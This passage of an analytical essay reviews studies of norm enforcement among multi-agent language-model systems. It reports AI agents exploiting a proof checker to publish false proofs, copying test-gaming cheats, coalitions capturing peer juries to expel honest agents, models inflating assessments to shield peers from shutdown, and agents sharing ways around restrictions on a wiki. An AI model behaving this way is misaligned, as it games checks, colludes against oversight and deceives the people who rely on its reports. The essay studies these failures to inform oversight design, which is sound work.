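The converts behaved much as the inspection game predicts. They saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. Honest work was also no longer worthwhile, because each statement went permanently to the first agent whose proof the checker accepted. An agent could work on a genuine proof for a long time and then lose the statement to a cheat.

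The whistleblowers are harder to explain. One, prover-beta, examined the library, told three other agents what had happened, asked the organisers to disqualify the cheats, and stopped proving anything until they did. Another, prover-rho, confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to exploit the flaw, posted a public warning and left the simulation. Several whistleblowers and some of the converts suggested repairs to the checker.

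None of this stopped the false proofs. The agents' complaints went to an address that nobody checked during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise its author. Paglieri and colleagues recommend giving agents such tools, with penalties that grow with repeated offences. They draw on Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries. They also note that the channels that spread the flaw also let other agents discover the fraud, so cutting off communication would have prevented the audits too.

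The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs. But the 24% figure may be too high for agents that don't suspect they are in an experiment. One whistleblower, prover-phi, wrote that somebody had inserted the open problems to see whether the agents would cheat. An agent that suspects this has a reason to behave well that it would lack on an ordinary website.

### Juries that can expel

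Google DeepMind's next study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (4 December 2026), gave agents the powers the whistleblowers had lacked. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Each simulation again had 100 agents and 71 conjectures in Lean, but most agents now ran on newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon.

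Without governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. The rate in the first study was similar, at 48% (34 false proofs for 71 statements). When the agents had tools to retract proofs and expel the agents that wrote them, they retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender in the runs that tested this, although nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another. They did not sanction any honest agents.

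This is strong evidence that the first group of whistleblowers failed because they lacked power, not will. It is weaker evidence that agents monitor spontaneously, because an agent that finds a tool for disputing proofs among its options may infer that the designer expects it to use the tool. The experiment also averaged five or six runs per condition, so it could have missed rare failures. If a set of tools failed in one run out of ten, six runs would show no failure about 53% of the time.

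The tools stopped working when dishonest agents coordinated. A coalition of about half the agents could take over the peer juries, which decide on sanctions, and use them to expel honest agents.

Such a takeover accelerates when juries can expel agents, which doesn't happen with a captured committee that can only accept or reject posts. Suppose a coalition has 50 of 100 agents and each jury consists of five agents drawn at random. The coalition has an even chance of a majority on any jury. If it expels ten honest agents and loses none of its own, that chance rises to 61%, and after 25 expulsions it is 80%. Honest juries can expel members of the coalition in the same way, so whichever side gets ahead early tends to stay ahead. A site could slow this down by suspending agents instead of expelling them, or by letting expelled agents appeal to a new jury.

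Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than peer juries did. The explanation depends on how the researchers selected each kind of jury, which EconoTimes does not report. If independent jurors come from outside the group that writes the proofs, a coalition of provers cannot outvote them, however large it is. Police agents offer similar protection only if the coalition cannot get its members into the police. In both cases, a coalition that gained control of choosing the jurors could still take over.

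EconoTimes also gives no figure for the resources the checking used, so readers cannot tell whether the agents would have gained by leaving the work to others, or whether juries used more computing power than the fraud wasted.

Another experiment let agents write the rules as well as enforce them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents share a fishery that collapses if they catch too much. They can pass laws that penalise excessive catches, move resources between agents or remove an agent from the group. When fish were abundant, these powers raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which all five agents survived.

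The advantage disappeared when the fishery could not feed all five agents. They drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that removed a member, but voted them down. Giving agents a power does not guarantee that they will use it. Their reluctance may not be a defect, however, because the agents they declined to remove had broken no rule, while the DeepMind juries were dealing with fraud.

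### Rejected cheats still spread

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines why many agents copied a method that their instructions forbade. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The rules prohibited tailoring programs to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed or report the faulty test, while a cheating agent wrote a program that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

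Most of the experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty.

Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions. The sentence doesn't permit cheating, but it reveals what the system rewards by explaining that the system accepts programs that pass the visible tests. When single agents received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team members received an empty record without the sentence, only 4 of 68 did.

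In later rounds, the record included teammates' programs. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of the reason is that agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission. In a separate experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the author reduced this to 68%.

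That 68% is hard to reconcile with the inspection game, because the agents had just read about a penalty for an identical cheat. Vaid's second explanation is that the record also shows agents how to cheat. An agent whose correct program keeps failing can see code that passes, and language models readily imitate examples they are shown.

An AI reviewer that judged each program instead of relying on the tests gave only partial protection against cheating. It approved 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated as well. If six teammates can see each rejected cheat and about a third of them copy it, one cheat leads to roughly two more. This is a rough calculation, since some teammates would see several cheats at once, but it suggests that cheating can keep spreading even when a reviewer rejects almost all of it.

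The posting example assumes that a checker who finds a violation prevents all of its harm, but Vaid's results show that this is true only if no other poster sees the discarded post. Peer checking cannot fully meet that condition, because the checkers are also posters. A central monitor writes no posts of its own, whereas a committee of ten exposes the violation to ten agents that may want to copy it. The risk is probably lower than Vaid's figures suggest, because Vaid's agents saw the cheats as solutions to a problem they had to solve, while checkers would see a violation as material to judge.

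### When a warning helps

Honest agents can counteract a cheat's example by speaking up. Vaid had some of them post a message in the team's chat naming the faulty test and the rule. The effect depended on whether the system had already accepted the cheat.

| Situation | Without a warning | With one warning |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, cheat unlabelled | 54 of 84 cheated | 18 of 84 cheated |
| Six teammates, one of them a cheater, cheat unlabelled | 61 of 80 cheated | 12 of 80 cheated |
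| Networks of 256 agents, after three further rounds, cheat unlabelled | 30% cheated | 12% cheated |
| Teams, cheat accepted | Nearly all cheated | 82% cheated |

A second warning reduced the number in the second row from 12 to 2. In the fourth row, the warning still helped a little, but most agents trusted the label more than their teammate. A message from the cheater recommending the cheat made no difference, probably because the code itself was already persuasive.

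The networks show how a single offender can affect a large group. Each of the 256 agents saw the programs of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid also planted 64 honest agents in each network. Cheating stayed close to its initial level when these agents posted warnings but nearly tripled when they stayed silent.

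Agents that stayed honest but said nothing may even have made cheating more likely. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated when the record was empty. To other agents, a teammate that follows the rules and fails looks like one that isn't good enough, so they may look for a different method.

Vaid argues that timing also explains why the whistleblowers in the first DeepMind study failed, because the library had accepted the false proofs before anyone raised the alarm. This is plausible, but those whistleblowers also had to persuade others within 27 minutes and could not remove anything. The second DeepMind study suggests that late action can work if agents can do more than object. Its agents also acted after the system had accepted the false proofs, but they could retract the proofs and expel the agents that wrote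 them. Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading, and these retractions are encouraging evidence that it would.

The evidence is less clear on how far the habit carries over to other work. In one experiment, agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents whose first problem had come with a record of an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost vanished (39% and 32%). In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. The cheating therefore seems to depend on what an agent can see at the time. If so, cleaning up a shared record would be worthwhile.

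Cheating rates also differed greatly between models. When agents could see one accepted cheat, 86% of those running GPT-4.1 cheated, as did 58% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid warns against reading this as a ranking of developers, because a study by Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted.

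### Alarms that stop nothing

The whistleblowers detected the fraud but could do nothing about it. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Wang (2026) argues that the same gap between detecting violations and being able to act on them explains the failures in Emergence World, a simulation in which the company Emergence AI let language-model agents live together without supervision. Wang describes three kinds of collapse, all of which occurred without an outside attack: criminal acts, starvation and enforced conformity.

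Wang's own experiments address a narrower case, in which an agent program reviews its own plan before acting on it, as many do. In five widely used designs, including Reflexion and LangChain, one part of the program can flag a step as dangerous, but the part that carries out the plan doesn't have to stop. Wang inserted a harmful step into the plans of agents doing tasks such as managing email or files, then compared the results when a flag was only advice and when it halted the agent.

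When flags were advisory, the attack succeeded in 48.3% of pooled runs with commercial and open models. When a flag halted the agent, the attack succeeded in 10.8% of pooled runs, and in at most 2% of runs with the five commercial models. False alarms stopped no more than 2% of harmless tasks. The reviewing part of the program was identical in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from acting on its warnings.

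Wang expresses the idea with two probabilities. Let p_d be the chance that the review flags a harmful step and p_e the chance that the agent then stops. Wang's formula puts the success rate of attacks at

1 − p_d · p_e

or higher. If p_e is zero, every attack should succeed however good the detection is. Improving detection is then worthless, much as a speed camera would be if nobody sent out the fines.

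The general point is right, but the measurements do not fit the formula, which assumes that every attack succeeds unless a flag stops it. With p_e at zero, the formula gives a success rate of 100%, but the measured rate was 48.3%. With enforcement, Wang's estimate of p_d implies a success rate of at least 29%, but the measured rate was 10.8%. Multiplying the formula by 0.483, the success rate without enforcement, accounts for the attacks that fail anyway. Binding flags then appear to have stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

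The inference from these tests to Emergence World is much weaker. The tests involve an agent that reviews its own plan while an attacker interferes with it, but the simulation had many agents and no attacker. Wang calls the simulation a "motivating analogy". Wang's description of the three collapses also points to different causes. Enforcement failed among the agents running Grok. Detection failed among those running GPT, and inconclusive verdicts paralysed them. The agents running Claude did enforce their norms, but so uniformly that they suppressed dissent, so more enforcement would hardly have helped them.

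Showing that missing enforcement caused the collapses would require rerunning the simulation with enforcement added and everything else unchanged. The second DeepMind study made this kind of comparison for mathematical fraud, and it supports Wang's general claim better than Wang's own experiments do.

Wang's results also suggest that bringing in a different model may not fix detection. Wang compared four defences with enforcement switched on, and having another model review the plan was the weakest. Wang attributes this to blind spots that models share because their developers train them for safety in similar ways, which fits the correlated errors that Kohli found among AI judges.

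### Agents that protect their peers

An agent may also detect a violation and decide not to report it. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. They found that an agent assessing another agent's work may inflate the assessment if it believes a bad one could get the other agent shut down.

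Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes Dawn Song, who led the study, as warning that oversight breaks down if the monitor protects its peer. The article also cites critics who think the results may reflect how the experiment was structured more than any tendency of AI agents to cooperate.

If the effect is real, harsher sanctions could make peer monitoring less reliable, because checkers would be more reluctant to trigger them. Yet the juries in the second DeepMind study expelled every offender. Perhaps the agents considered expulsion from a project less serious than a shutdown, or perhaps they had less sympathy for a rival prover who committed fraud than for a subordinate who did poor work. A designer could avoid any such effect by not telling checkers what happens to the agents they report.

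Other agents have protected their peers by warning them. Bau Lab (2026), a university research group, describes an agent called Doug that noticed a recurring pattern of manipulation and, without being told to, warned another agent, Mira. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy. They also turned away an attacker who impersonated their owner, although their identity check was circular and they reached the right conclusion partly by luck.

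Agents that share a channel may use it to help one another evade restrictions rather than to police one another. Clark also describes an incident in June 2026, when OpenAI agents with a web-search task found a way to write on an obscure German wiki. They left about 18,000 posts, in which they exchanged answers and ways around their restrictions. Clark mentions no agent that objected. Activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

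### Why would an agent check without pay?

The whistleblowers had no prospect of a reward for complaining. If their complaints had led the organisers to reopen the 34 statements, the average gain would have been at most a third of a statement per agent, and agents that kept quiet would have gained just as much. Sharing in the gain without complaining is the usual reason for free-riding, but nearly a quarter of the agents still complained.

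Some whistleblowers plainly made a sacrifice. Prover-beta stopped work while there was still credit to earn, and prover-rho left altogether. This counts against the possible reply that checking was no burden to the agents because a language model doesn't get tired and somebody else pays for the computing power. If α were zero, the theory would no longer predict that agents will refuse to check, but it would still give them no reason to check.

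Training is a more likely explanation. Developers train their models to follow instructions and to be honest, and the models learn from human writing, in which people often object to cheats. The instructions in the first DeepMind study also forbade cheating, and an agent trained to take such a rule seriously may treat reporting violations as part of obeying it. In Fehr and Gächter's experiments, people similarly paid to punish free-riders.

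If training is the cause, willingness to check depends on the model and its instructions, so designers can't count on it in every agent that joins an open site. Vaid found that Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, while GPT-5.6 Luna usually copied the cheat, and that a single sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 6% to 44%. In the fishery, one sentence in the instructions also affected how readily agents would sacrifice others or themselves.

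On a commercial site, each agent's owner writes those sentences. All 100 agents in the DeepMind experiments worked for the same researchers, and none had an owner who would lose money if the agent spent time on an audit. A shoe company could tell its agent to ignore violations unless they hurt the company, or to report its competitors at every opportunity. Even without malice, a company might lead its agent to ignore violations just by telling it to concentrate on sales.

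Competition between owners would also discourage unpaid checking. Suppose 24% of the agents on the posting site together check every post, with b = 0.2 and α = 0.1 as before. Each of them makes about 4.2 checks per unit of time, which lowers its payoff by 0.42. All agents get 0.8 from their own posts, so the checkers keep only 0.38. An owner who compares results will see that agents that never check do about twice as well. If owners then copy the more successful agents, unpaid checking will decline as vengefulness did in Galan and Izquierdo's simulations.

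Will Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that misbehaviour that arises during a task may be correlated across copies of a model, and that a group can be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself. If 24% of agents raise the alarm because of independent differences between them, a group of 20 will almost always contain at least one whistleblower. But if the differences come from what each agent happens to see, a situation that makes one copy misbehave could make them all misbehave, and the group might contain no whistleblowers.

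The experiments have barely tested one prediction of the theory. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement cannot last among self-interested agents, because checkers stop checking once there is nothing to find. The second DeepMind study achieved perfect enforcement in some conditions, but its agents had fraud to find. A proper test would give agents other work to do on a site where nobody breaks a norm for months, and then introduce a violation. Agents with a trained sense of duty might still be checking by then, while agents that respond to what they see in front of them, as Vaid's seem to, might have stopped long before.

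### Proofs are an easy case

Both DeepMind studies used formal proofs, which are unusually easy to verify. Lean breaks an argument into steps that a program can check without judgement. Once an agent knows about a flaw in the checker, it can point to the place where a false proof exploits the flaw, and others can confirm it. In the posting example's terms, α is low and confirming a reported violation takes almost no effort.

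The juries sanctioned no honest agents, probably in part because an agent accused of fraud could let anyone examine its proof. The result is therefore better evidence that juries would spare honest agents under rules about copied photographs or faulty code than under rules about defamation or fairness, where honest jurors may disagree.

The violations were easy to verify, but 62% of agents in the first study never realised that anything was wrong, even though the false proofs were in a library that all of them could read. They were busy with their own work and trusted the checker's label. Tokens are meant to reward agents for deciding to look.

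Good evidence also didn't protect the juries from capture. When a coalition expelled honest agents, anyone could in principle have confirmed that those agents' proofs were sound, but the rules enforced the jury's vote regardless of the evidence. For violations that can be proved, a site could carry out an expulsion only if the jury identifies a false step in the proof and a program confirms the error. That program would need to be separate from the one that originally accepted the proof, because a flawed checker would reject evidence against proofs that exploit its flaw.
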